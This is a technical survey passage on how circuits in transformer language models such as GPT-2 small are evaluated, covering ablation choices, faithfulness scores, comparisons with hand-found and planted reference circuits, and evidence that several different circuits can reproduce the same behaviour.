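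Geng and colleagues also ran four automatic methods on Docstring, limiting each to the reference's 24 edges. Average agreement with the model was 37.2% for edge-level subnetwork probing, 36.0% for ACDC, 34.5% for EAP-IG and 27.9% for EAP. Three of the methods scored higher than the published circuit, but with only 100 test prompts, leads this small could be due to chance. None of the circuits is good, and the size limit may be the main reason. When Conmy and colleagues allowed ACDC 98 edges and optimised it for logit difference, its circuit scored 0.32, not far below the full model's 0.48.

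### Six choices in the test

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has the wrong components, because the score also depends on how researchers run the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders identified six choices involved in running it and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way. The table shows the choices behind the 87% figure for the IOI circuit and those used in ACDC.

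| Choice | Options | Original test of the IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, or noise | Mean | Resampled |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified | All |
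| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The two differ on four of the six, so researchers who score ACDC against the IOI circuit are comparing answers to two somewhat different questions.

An invented example shows why it matters whether we ablate nodes or edges. Suppose that in a published circuit diagram, head A feeds head B, which feeds the output. B adds 3.0 to the logit difference. A also has a direct path to the output that subtracts 0.6, but the diagram omits it. Heads outside the circuit add 0.3, so the full model scores 2.7. If we ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, A keeps all its outgoing paths, including the omitted one, and the circuit scores 2.4, or 89% of the full model. If we ablate every edge outside the circuit, we also remove the omitted path, and the score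 rises to 3.0, or 111%. Although the node ablation result looks more reassuring, edge ablation is the right test for this diagram because it specifies which edges are in the circuit.

Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real IOI circuit. Its median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges only at the specified token positions, the method that best represents the published hypothesis. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and fell again when they ablated edges at every token position. Scores were higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

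The measured match between a circuit and the full model also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 80%, but the average of the two ratios, 50% and 200%, is 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation. The second gave a substantially higher figure for their circuit. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts, a few of which scored tens of thousands of percent.

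In Docstring, the edge-level circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Limiting the test to the token positions in the published circuit lowered its scores. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit's heads also matter at other positions.

### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues went further, concluding from these results that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit. To complete an IOI sentence, GPT-2 small has to predict that the next word is a name and then choose which name. Zero ablation removes the signals for both steps, so a circuit must include the parts that handle each. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit needs only the parts that choose between the names.

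Miller and colleagues used two compiled models to show how much it can matter if the reference circuit and the search use different kinds of ablation. One model computes the fraction of "x" tokens and needs its position edge only under zero ablation. The other reverses lists. Conmy and colleagues had used the edges needed under zero ablation as the reference, while their search methods used resampling, and ACDC's edge AUROC for the list-reversing model was only 0.200. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both the reference and the search, and made all the methods work on edges, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

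Changing the ablation can also change which method appears best, even when the hand-found reference stays the same. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with a gradient-based method that scores whole components. With resampling, ACDC scored 0.869 and the other method scored 0.789. With zero ablation, ACDC scored 0.539 and the other method scored 0.792.

### What does a mismatch show?

Seth and colleagues compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They took the 15 components that each method ranked highest and counted how many were among 15 of the 26 heads in the original hand-found circuit. The first score in the table measures how well the circuit performs when everything outside it is replaced with corrupted signals, and the second when everything outside it is set to zero. In both, 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

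| Method | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Listed heads found, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that chooses its intermediate steps differently. IBCircuit learns a mask. CD-T splits each signal into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the network.

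The three EAP methods have perfect patching scores but found only 60–67% of the listed heads. That is far better than chance, since 15 components picked at random would include only one or two of them. The perfect scores are compatible with the missing heads because the scores and the head counts probably describe circuits of very different sizes. Seth and colleagues used a setting at which circuits in another of their models kept 70% of all components. The missing heads may well be in the larger circuit but rank below the top 15. Calling their absence an error would require evidence that they matter more than the components ranked above them.

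CD-T found none of the listed heads, yet its circuit did well on both tests. Twelve of its 15 components are MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left out of their analysis, so at most three could have matched the listed heads. Because the model needs its MLP blocks for this task, the mismatch could be mostly a difference in scope rather than a mistake on either side. ACDC's poor result may also come from how the methods were compared. Seth and colleagues attribute it to the step that converts ACDC's edges into a fixed number of components.

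Researchers can investigate such mismatches one at a time, as the Docstring circuit shows. Conmy and colleagues compared the heads in ACDC's 34-edge circuit with the eight that Heimersheim and Janiak had tested. Five heads appeared in both. ACDC found one extra head, but Heimersheim and Janiak had added it to a later version of their circuit because it improved performance. ACDC missed three heads. Two were irrelevant on these prompts, and the third plays a supporting role and was included when ACDC was allowed more edges. A simple count would give ACDC one false positive and three false negatives, but at most one of these four looks like an error by ACDC.

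### Why researchers still use hand-found circuits

Circuits found by hand come from models that were trained normally rather than designed to contain them. A method that does well on these circuits at least works despite backup heads, weak effects and other complications of normal training, which planted circuits may lack.

Circuits found by hand also rest on more than one kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns and weights, and they also tested a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the original name instead, the rate was 0.4%.

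Wang and colleagues chose a 26-head circuit even though a smaller one, without the backup and negative name movers, scored better on faithfulness. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. A program that only maximised faithfulness would not have chosen the larger circuit over the smaller one. Wang and colleagues kept the extra heads because other experiments showed that the model uses them, or falls back on them when the main ones fail.

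This independence is limited. As Miller and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues' path patching is essentially resampling applied to one edge at a time, and ACDC automates and extends it. If ACDC agrees with the IOI circuit, that may be partly because both come from the same kind of experiment. The attention patterns, the weights and the prediction about repeated names are better independent evidence, but they mostly concern what particular heads do and offer much less support for most of the 1,041 edges.

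*MechRL* trains an agent to remove edges, and one of its three checks on the resulting circuits is whether they contain components found by hand. It justifies this check on the grounds that people found these components without using the agent's reward. Across six behaviours that the agent had not trained on, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 components named in earlier work. But these circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and the model has only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so a large circuit could include many of the named components just because its edges connect to most of the model. The paper doesn't report how many other components the circuits contain, or how many of the 44 a random circuit of the same size would recover. The hand-found circuits also vary in quality. The one for gendered pronouns comes from a hackathon report whose title describes the circuit as "preliminary".

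Hand-found circuits are better evidence of what belongs in a circuit than of what doesn't. If an automated method returns a small circuit without the name mover heads from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, that is a good reason to doubt the method, since several kinds of experiment support those heads' role in the task. An extra head is much weaker evidence of an error, because the IOI circuit was known to be incomplete when it was published. Measuring precision against such a reference can penalise a method for correctly finding a head that the manual search missed.

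### How connectomics settles disagreements

The people who make reference reconstructions in connectomics also make mistakes. But if two annotators disagree about whether a branch belongs to a neuron, they and a third person can re-examine the same voxels. The image may be too unclear to settle the question, but whether the branch belonged to that neuron doesn't depend on what the annotators wanted to study.

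GPT-2 small's weights do not change, so anyone can repeat an intervention on it exactly. But researchers often don't agree on which intervention to use to decide whether an edge belongs in a circuit. They can resolve a disagreement about an edge only after agreeing on the prompts, the units and the ablation. A published list of edges is therefore a usable reference only if it comes with those details.

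## Does a high faithfulness score mean that the circuit is right?

Researchers can compute faithfulness for any model and any behaviour because it needs no reference circuit. These three properties of a circuit are separate: whether its edges match the true ones, whether it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is ablated, and whether it still does so on prompts not used in the search. Researchers often conflate them when they take a high faithfulness score as a sign that the search found the right edges.

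In the invented three-head network, for example, head A alone has a nearly perfect score although it leaves out head C.

### Why overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with faithfulness in GPT-2 small. EAP's circuits shared most of their components with reference circuits, but on several tasks they were much less faithful than EAP-IG's. The worst case was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and the corrupted prompt has "key" instead of "keys". EAP's circuits for this task were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of their heads had no incoming edges, so they could only pass on corrupted signals. When Hanna and colleagues removed such heads, the circuits with 100 and 200 edges were left empty. The other methods avoided this failure by giving a high score to the edge from the input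 embedding to the first MLP block.

A single missing edge can stop a circuit from working. Suppose the true circuit for this task has 100 edges, and information about the noun can reach the rest of the circuit only through the first MLP block. A search finds 99 edges and adds no spurious ones, but misses the edge from the embedding to that block. During the test, the block receives "key" instead of "keys". Every later edge then carries the signal for a singular noun, so the circuit behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt and its normalised faithfulness is 0. If the search had instead missed an edge responsible for 1% of the effect, faithfulness would be 0.99. Precision is 100% and recall is 99% in both cases.

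EAP-IG's circuits were generally more faithful than EAP's, partly because EAP-IG ranked the most important edges well. Hanna and colleagues compared both methods' rankings with the measured effect of ablating each edge separately. EAP's ranking was closer to the measured one over all edges, and EAP-IG's was closer only among roughly the top 50. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap measures should weight edges by their importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

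A circuit can also gain faithfulness by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. In another task, the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". EAP-IG, using KL divergence, found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits chosen by the measured effects never scored as high. Hanna and colleagues considered this a reason for caution, because EAP-IG might have missed such heads.

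They also ran circuits for nine tasks on one another's prompts. Across pairs of tasks, faithfulness correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones usually do. Moderate overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital task while the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task, probably because the category circuit is much larger. Under resampling, an extra edge carries the same signal as in the intact model, so adding one seldom lowers faithfulness, and the complete model always has perfect faithfulness.

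Bayat Makou and colleagues found an even wider gap in the Pythia family of language models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. In the 160-million-parameter model, the researchers gave EAP-IG as many edges as ACDC had used. The two circuits shared 42% of their combined edges, but ACDC's circuit answered correctly 92% of the time and EAP-IG's 15%. The researchers note that methods which rank edges independently can return pieces that don't connect into a working circuit.

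### Can faithfulness pick the better of two circuits?

Larger circuits tend to score higher on faithfulness, so a fair test has to compare circuits of equal size. Geng and colleagues made such circuits by editing reference circuits from fourteen tasks. Four of the tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion) use circuits found by hand in ordinarily trained models. The other ten use planted circuits from InterpBench. Each edit removed some of the reference circuit's edges at random and added the same number from outside it. The smallest edits replaced one edge, and the largest replaced 75% of the edges. For acronym completion, the edits replaced attention heads instead of edges.

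Each circuit had two scores. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence on 100 validation prompts. Held-out agreement was the share of answers on 100 new prompts that matched the full model's when everything outside the circuit was resampled. For Greater-Than, the second score was based on correct later years instead of matching answers. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with lower held-out agreement has higher faithfulness.

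Geng and colleagues found misranked pairs in all fourteen tasks, even when they used resampling for both scores. The share of misranked pairs ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%. The next table pools their results for about 206,000 pairs of edited circuits. The last row counts only pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had held-out agreement at least five percentage points lower than the other circuit's.

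| Ablation used for faithfulness | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked pairs | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% |
| Misranked by at least five points | 0.7% | 3.1% | 22.7% |

With resampling, large mistakes were rare. But many of these pairs are easy to rank because one circuit is lightly edited and the other heavily edited. Among IOI circuits that each differed from the reference by a single edge, 26% of pairs were misranked.

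Zero ablation did far worse than resampling. On Greater-Than, the misranking rate was 53.4% with zero ablation, no better than chance, and 4.4% with resampling. The circuits and their held-out agreement were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the replacement signals. The choice of score mattered less. With resampling, logit difference misranked 6.1% of all pairs and probability difference misranked 5.2%.

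#### Circuits from real searches

Random edits are a mild test, because a search program returns circuits it has already selected for good scores. Geng and colleagues therefore ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, with different prompts each time, and compared the circuits each method returned. The table covers the four tasks in ordinarily trained models. The figure in brackets is the average held-out agreement lost, in percentage points, by choosing the more faithful circuit of a misranked pair.

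| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

On the InterpBench tasks, the rates with resampling were lower for EAP-IG (2.5%), EAP (7.2%) and ACDC (8.4%), but higher for subnetwork probing (16.2%).

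With resampling, the losses average one or two points, or one or two prompts out of 100. Another set of test prompts might well reverse the order of many such pairs. Serious failures are uncommon. Across the three kinds of ablation, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on these four tasks. In 144 of those, the loss was at least five points.

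The faithfulness score may be right in some of the cases counted as misrankings. KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, while held-out agreement compares only the top answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first circuit's top answer differs from the model's, but its divergence is only 0.007, compared with 0.41 for the second. The second circuit does better on held-out agreement, although many people would say that the first describes the model more accurately. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree like this.

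### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to "context distortion". Ablation replaces some of the inputs to a circuit's components, so those components compute under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. This can disrupt one circuit more than another, and the less disrupted circuit gets the higher score.

Suppose head H adds 3.0 to the logit difference in the intact model, but only 0.5 without a signal from an MLP block. Head K adds 1.0 with or without that signal. Two circuits of equal size differ only in that one contains H and the other contains K, and neither includes the edge from the MLP block. If we replace the block's signal, the circuit with K comes closer to the full model's output, even though H adds three times as much as K in the intact model. If we restore the signal, the circuit with H comes closer.

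Geng and colleagues tried this kind of repair on 100 misranked pairs from their discovery runs. They chose pairs that were misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts and differed by at least half a point, with an average difference of 3.36 points. They grouped the edges outside each circuit by the component they lead into, then restored the intact model's signals on randomly chosen groups, leaving the circuits unchanged. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, ten at each of five levels between 80% and 5% of the groups. An attempt succeeded if it ranked the better circuit higher on the validation prompts and then on the held-out ones.

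At least one attempt succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant restoring the signals on 17 edges into a single component.

These results show that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them, but the reason is less clear. With fifty attempts, a close ranking could flip by luck, although the check on held-out prompts makes this less likely. It would also help to know how often similar restorations overturn a correct ranking. Another possibility is that the restored signals belong in the circuit. In the example, we could say either that ablation puts H at an unfair disadvantage or that the circuit with H is missing the edge from the MLP block. Geng and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that future methods test whether the sources of such signals should be part of the circuit.

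Held-out agreement is also a limited test of which circuit is better, because it measures behaviour under ablation. Geng and colleagues resample everything outside the circuit when they measure it, so any distortion caused by resampling affects both held-out agreement and faithfulness. A circuit with high held-out agreement may still have the wrong edges. The experiments therefore show that faithfulness can favour a circuit that behaves worse, but they don't show how often it favours one whose edges are further from the truth.

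### What happens when the true circuit is known

The ten InterpBench tasks give some evidence about edges, because each edited circuit is a planted circuit with a known share of its edges replaced. The table shows average held-out agreement for three of the tasks, listed by their InterpBench numbers.

| Edges replaced | Task 113 | Task 93 | Task 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.3% |
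| One | 99.9% | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 65.5% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 3.1% | 10.8% | 90.2% |

Agreement falls as the number of wrong edges rises, so it is some evidence of whether the edges are right. But very different circuits can have the same level of agreement. At a score of about 91%, a tenth of the edges are wrong in task 113, while half could be wrong in task 111. Agreement in task 111 levels off near 90%, perhaps because one answer is right most of the time and even a broken circuit gives it. In task 93, replacing just one of the 111 edges lowers agreement by seven points on average.

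The edits overstate how many true edges a circuit has lost, because the planted circuits in this test include every outgoing edge of their components, and some of those edges may not matter.

With resampling, no planted or hand-found circuit had a lower faithfulness score than a version of itself with half or more of its edges replaced. With zero ablation, the ranking could be completely wrong. In task 93, all 30 circuits with 75% of their edges replaced scored higher than the planted circuit, although they agreed with the model on only about 11% of answers. This fits the earlier finding that some InterpBench models rely on constants from components outside the planted circuit, which zero ablation removes.

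A search can also find circuits that behave better than the planted one. On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits had higher average held-out agreement than the planted circuit, and on the other both scored 100%. Since all the circuits for a task have the same number of edges, a circuit that does better than the planted one must contain at least one edge that the planted one doesn't. If we chose the circuit with the best behaviour, we would therefore reject the planted circuit on most of these tasks.

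#### Ranking methods by edges and by behaviour

Tan and colleagues measured edge recovery and behaviour for eight methods on the same 16 planted circuits. For edge recovery they used average precision, which summarises precision as a method includes more edges, and higher values are better. For behaviour they used the circuit–model distance, the area between a perfect normalised faithfulness of 1 and the method's actual faithfulness as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Lower distances are better, and a method whose circuits scored 0.8 at every size would have a distance of about 0.2.

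| Method | Average precision | Rank | Circuit–model distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 1 | 0.054 | 3 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 2 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.553 | 3 | 0.105 | 4 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.509 | 4 | 0.047 | 2 |
| Graph network | 0.489 | 5 | 0.179 | 7 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 6 | 0.168 | 6 |
| Graph network without messages | 0.379 | 7 | 0.190 | 8 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.352 | 8 | 0.138 | 5 |

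The rankings broadly agree. Their Spearman's rank correlation is 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only eight methods, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two measures rank 7 of the 28 pairs of methods in opposite orders.

The disagreements mostly follow from what each method optimises. Tan and colleagues trained the graph network to recover known edges, and it ranks better on edges than on behaviour. Subnetwork probing learns masks that preserve the model's output, and both versions rank better on behaviour than on edges. The node-level version recovered the fewest true edges of all eight methods but reproduced behaviour better than three others.

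This is useful evidence because the true circuits are known, but it doesn't settle how well faithfulness could be used to choose between rival circuits for one model. The figures compare methods, averaged over 16 models. They also depend mainly on very large circuits. The median planted circuit has 5.7% of the model's edges, but about 80% of the range over which the distance is measured covers circuits with more than a fifth of them. For most methods, circuits this large include nearly every true edge along with many spurious ones.

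### Keeping edges that the search did not select

A faithfulness score can also come from testing a larger circuit than the one a paper presents. Many researchers ablate only whole components, which keeps every outgoing edge of the components in the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the input embedding has 445 outgoing edges: three to each of the 144 attention heads, one to each of the 12 MLP blocks and one to the output. If a search selects only one of these edges, this kind of test keeps all 445.

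This caused the gap Bayat Makou and colleagues found between their two ways of testing a circuit. They ran ACDC on the copying task in five Pythia models, using four groups of prompts, each made from words of a different frequency, and a fifth group that mixed them. Some edges appeared in the circuits for all five groups, and the researchers tested this shared core on its own.

With only its own edges intact, the core had an accuracy between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. Keeping all the other outgoing edges of its components as well raised accuracy to between 0.51 and 0.99. The increase was greatest in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, where accuracy rose from about 0.12 to 0.97. The core alone could therefore hardly do the task in that model, although it looked almost complete under the more lenient test.

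These figures are for the shared core, which is only part of each circuit. ACDC's full circuits did much better on the stricter test, averaging 0.88 to 0.96 accuracy in the four larger models when tested on the kind of prompt used to find them. The lenient test is still fair for claims about components, but its results are misleading when used to support a particular set of edges.

### Getting the right answers but not the mistakes

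Models make mistakes, and a correct account of how a model works should predict them. Most faithfulness scores average over all prompts, so a circuit can score well by giving right answers even if it never reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) evaluates circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. It shares several authors with the misranking study.

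GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of them but reproduce none of its mistakes. The table shows the results for four IOI circuits with mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
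| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, without specifically rewarding correct answers. The circuits they found still failed to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges.

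The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the weight in an ACDC search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them, up from 9.3%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model got 38% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

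Another part of the explanation is that models tend to be wrong when two answers are nearly tied, and a small change can tip a near tie. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close calls, the gap disappeared in some settings. For one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for mistakes. The gap remained for all the IOI circuits. One Docstring circuit, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges, showed the opposite pattern, reproducing 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers.

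Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that, when restored at particular positions in the sentence, would make the hand-found IOI circuit reproduce more of the model's mistakes. They added 63 such combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced 41.3% of the mistakes at best. Shifting the circuit's output toward the wrong name reproduced only 20.4%, with about the same loss of correct answers.

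The added heads also helped explain the mistakes. Some carry information about the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were "snack", and the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 mistakes the additions had recovered. The original 26-head circuit has no part that reads the object, so it could not have explained these mistakes.

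This improvement would barely change an ordinary score. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by 31 prompts out of 26,000, or 0.1 percentage points. But reproducing mistakes doesn't prove that a circuit is correct. In one follow-up experiment, shifting the output toward the repeated name recovered at least as many mistakes as changing the replacement signals did, without adding any mechanism.

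### What faithfulness does establish

High faithfulness shows that the selected edges are enough to reproduce the output on the tested prompts, given the signals used to replace the other edges. This is informative for a small circuit, because most small sets of edges can't reproduce the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 ACDC circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100.

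A low score is usually more informative than a high one. If a circuit is supposed to be complete for a certain set of prompts and kind of ablation, and it fails under those conditions, it lacks something the behaviour needs. The planted circuits that failed under zero ablation show that a circuit can fail under a different kind of ablation without lacking anything the behaviour needs.

Faithfulness is also better at rejecting bad circuits than at choosing among good ones. With resampling, it reliably separated reference circuits from versions with half their edges replaced, but it misranked 13% to 24% of the pairs of circuits that search programs returned for ordinarily trained models. A lead of one or two prompts in a hundred is a poor reason to prefer one circuit's edges to another's.

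A circuit with a perfect faithfulness score can still include spurious edges and omit real ones. A circuit with 68 edges can have at most 68 spurious ones, but the number of missing edges has no similar limit. A backup head that becomes active only when another head fails may contribute nothing during the test, so omitting it may not lower the score. Two omitted edges with opposite effects can also cancel out.

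## Is there only one right circuit to find?

Counting spurious and missing edges makes sense only if there is one correct set of edges. Suppose a model has two sets of edges that share no members, each able to produce the same behaviour, and a benchmark lists only one. A program that returns the other set gets a precision and recall of zero, even though that set also produces the behaviour. Chen and colleagues call the belief in a single correct circuit the "functional anisotropy hypothesis" and argue that it is false for language models. In their view, researchers make this assumption both when they score a program against a planted circuit and when they reward the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour.

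### Two redundant paths

An invented network that chooses between "Mary" and "John" illustrates the disagreement. Two separate paths, P and Q, run from its input to its output. A working path adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right name, and nothing else affects the choice. The table shows three versions of the network. P alone gives a logit difference of 2 in all of them.

| Version | P's signal, intact | Q's signal, intact | Logit difference, intact | Q alone, zero ablation | Q alone, resampling |
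|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signals add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The output can't exceed 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q is a backup for P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, P and Q each give the right answer alone in every version of the network. A researcher who judges circuits by accuracy would therefore always report two perfect circuits with no edges in common.

If the signals from P and Q are added together, the intact network uses both paths, and the circuit is P and Q together. Either path alone gives the right name a probability of 88%, compared with 98% in the full network, so the pair would score higher on a measure that compares probabilities. If the output is instead capped at 2, each path alone reproduces it exactly, and no score based on the output can distinguish between P, Q and the pair.

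When Q is a backup, the intact network uses only P. Q stays inactive as long as P sends any signal, so zero-ablating P activates it. Resampling P's output from the corrupted prompt leaves Q inactive, because P still sends a signal, although one that favours neither name.

### Small networks in which every circuit can be tried

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that a computer could test every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that still gave every right answer after they removed the rest of the network.

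They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. One can build XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. A neuron counted as a particular gate if some division of its activity into "true" and "false" always matched that gate's output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each by this test, about 45,500 in total.

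Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions in the same way as each algorithm's variables. Interchange intervention training is meant to produce this property. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the number, up to four gates. This fits the researchers' expectation that a network trained on more tasks has less room for spare circuits. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

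These counts come from a lenient test. A circuit passes if it still gives the right answers when everything outside it is removed, and both P and Q would pass in every version of the invented network. A working circuit with a harmless extra edge also counts as a new circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation either, so choosing the smallest circuit may not solve this.

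### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, so Chen and colleagues changed a mask-learning search to look for different ones. They call their circuits "sheaves", because each must do the task with everything outside it set to zero. The search minimises

L = L(fidelity) + λ₁ · L(sparsity) + λ₂ · L(completeness) + λ₃ · L(overlap)

where the λs are weights. The fidelity term rewards right answers, the sparsity term keeps the circuit small, and the completeness term favours circuits without which the rest of the model fails. The overlap term is new:

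L(overlap) = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ)

The sum covers the edges of circuits already found, and |E| is the number of edges in the model. For each edge e, σ(lₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search moves towards keeping that edge. Reusing an edge therefore incurs a penalty, which pushes the search towards other edges.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, with accuracies from 91% to 100%. When Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

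Penalizing overlap probably leads the search to unusual solutions, but the penalty explains only part of the difference between circuits. Two IOI circuits found without it, from different random starting points, overlapped by only 18.5%. The two circuits that shared 4.1% of their edges shared 64.2% of their nodes, but each contained so many nodes that choosing them at random would have given an overlap of about 54%.

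#### A circuit with three edges

The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were enough for an accuracy above 90%. Chen and colleagues searched among them and found three that together reached 86.7%. These three form a path from the input embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which makes the right answer less likely in the intact model. A plausible explanation for why it helps here is that, with its query and key inputs set to zero, it cannot distinguish positions and so spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It then suppresses each name in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more, which favors "Mary". If this is right, the three-edge circuit solves IOI with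 a mechanism that depends on the ablation.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They take the single removals as evidence that no edge is indispensable. The larger drop from removing two is odd for edges that form a chain, since cutting a chain in two places should do no more harm than cutting it in one, so the edges may also affect the output through other paths.

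When the researchers barred the search from using the three edges, it could no longer find an IOI circuit that was more than 80% accurate. It succeeded again when they split the prompts by the order of the names. This is weak evidence that the model has another way to do IOI, because the right name always comes in the same place within each group. In prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a circuit that always picked the first name would be right every time.

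### A proof that different circuits can match

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each component's contribution simply adds to the residual stream. This leaves out the normalisation layers of a real transformer.
- Keeping or removing edges changes the output approximately linearly.
- The full model prefers its answer by a clear margin, and ablating everything outside a circuit moves each logit by less than half that margin.

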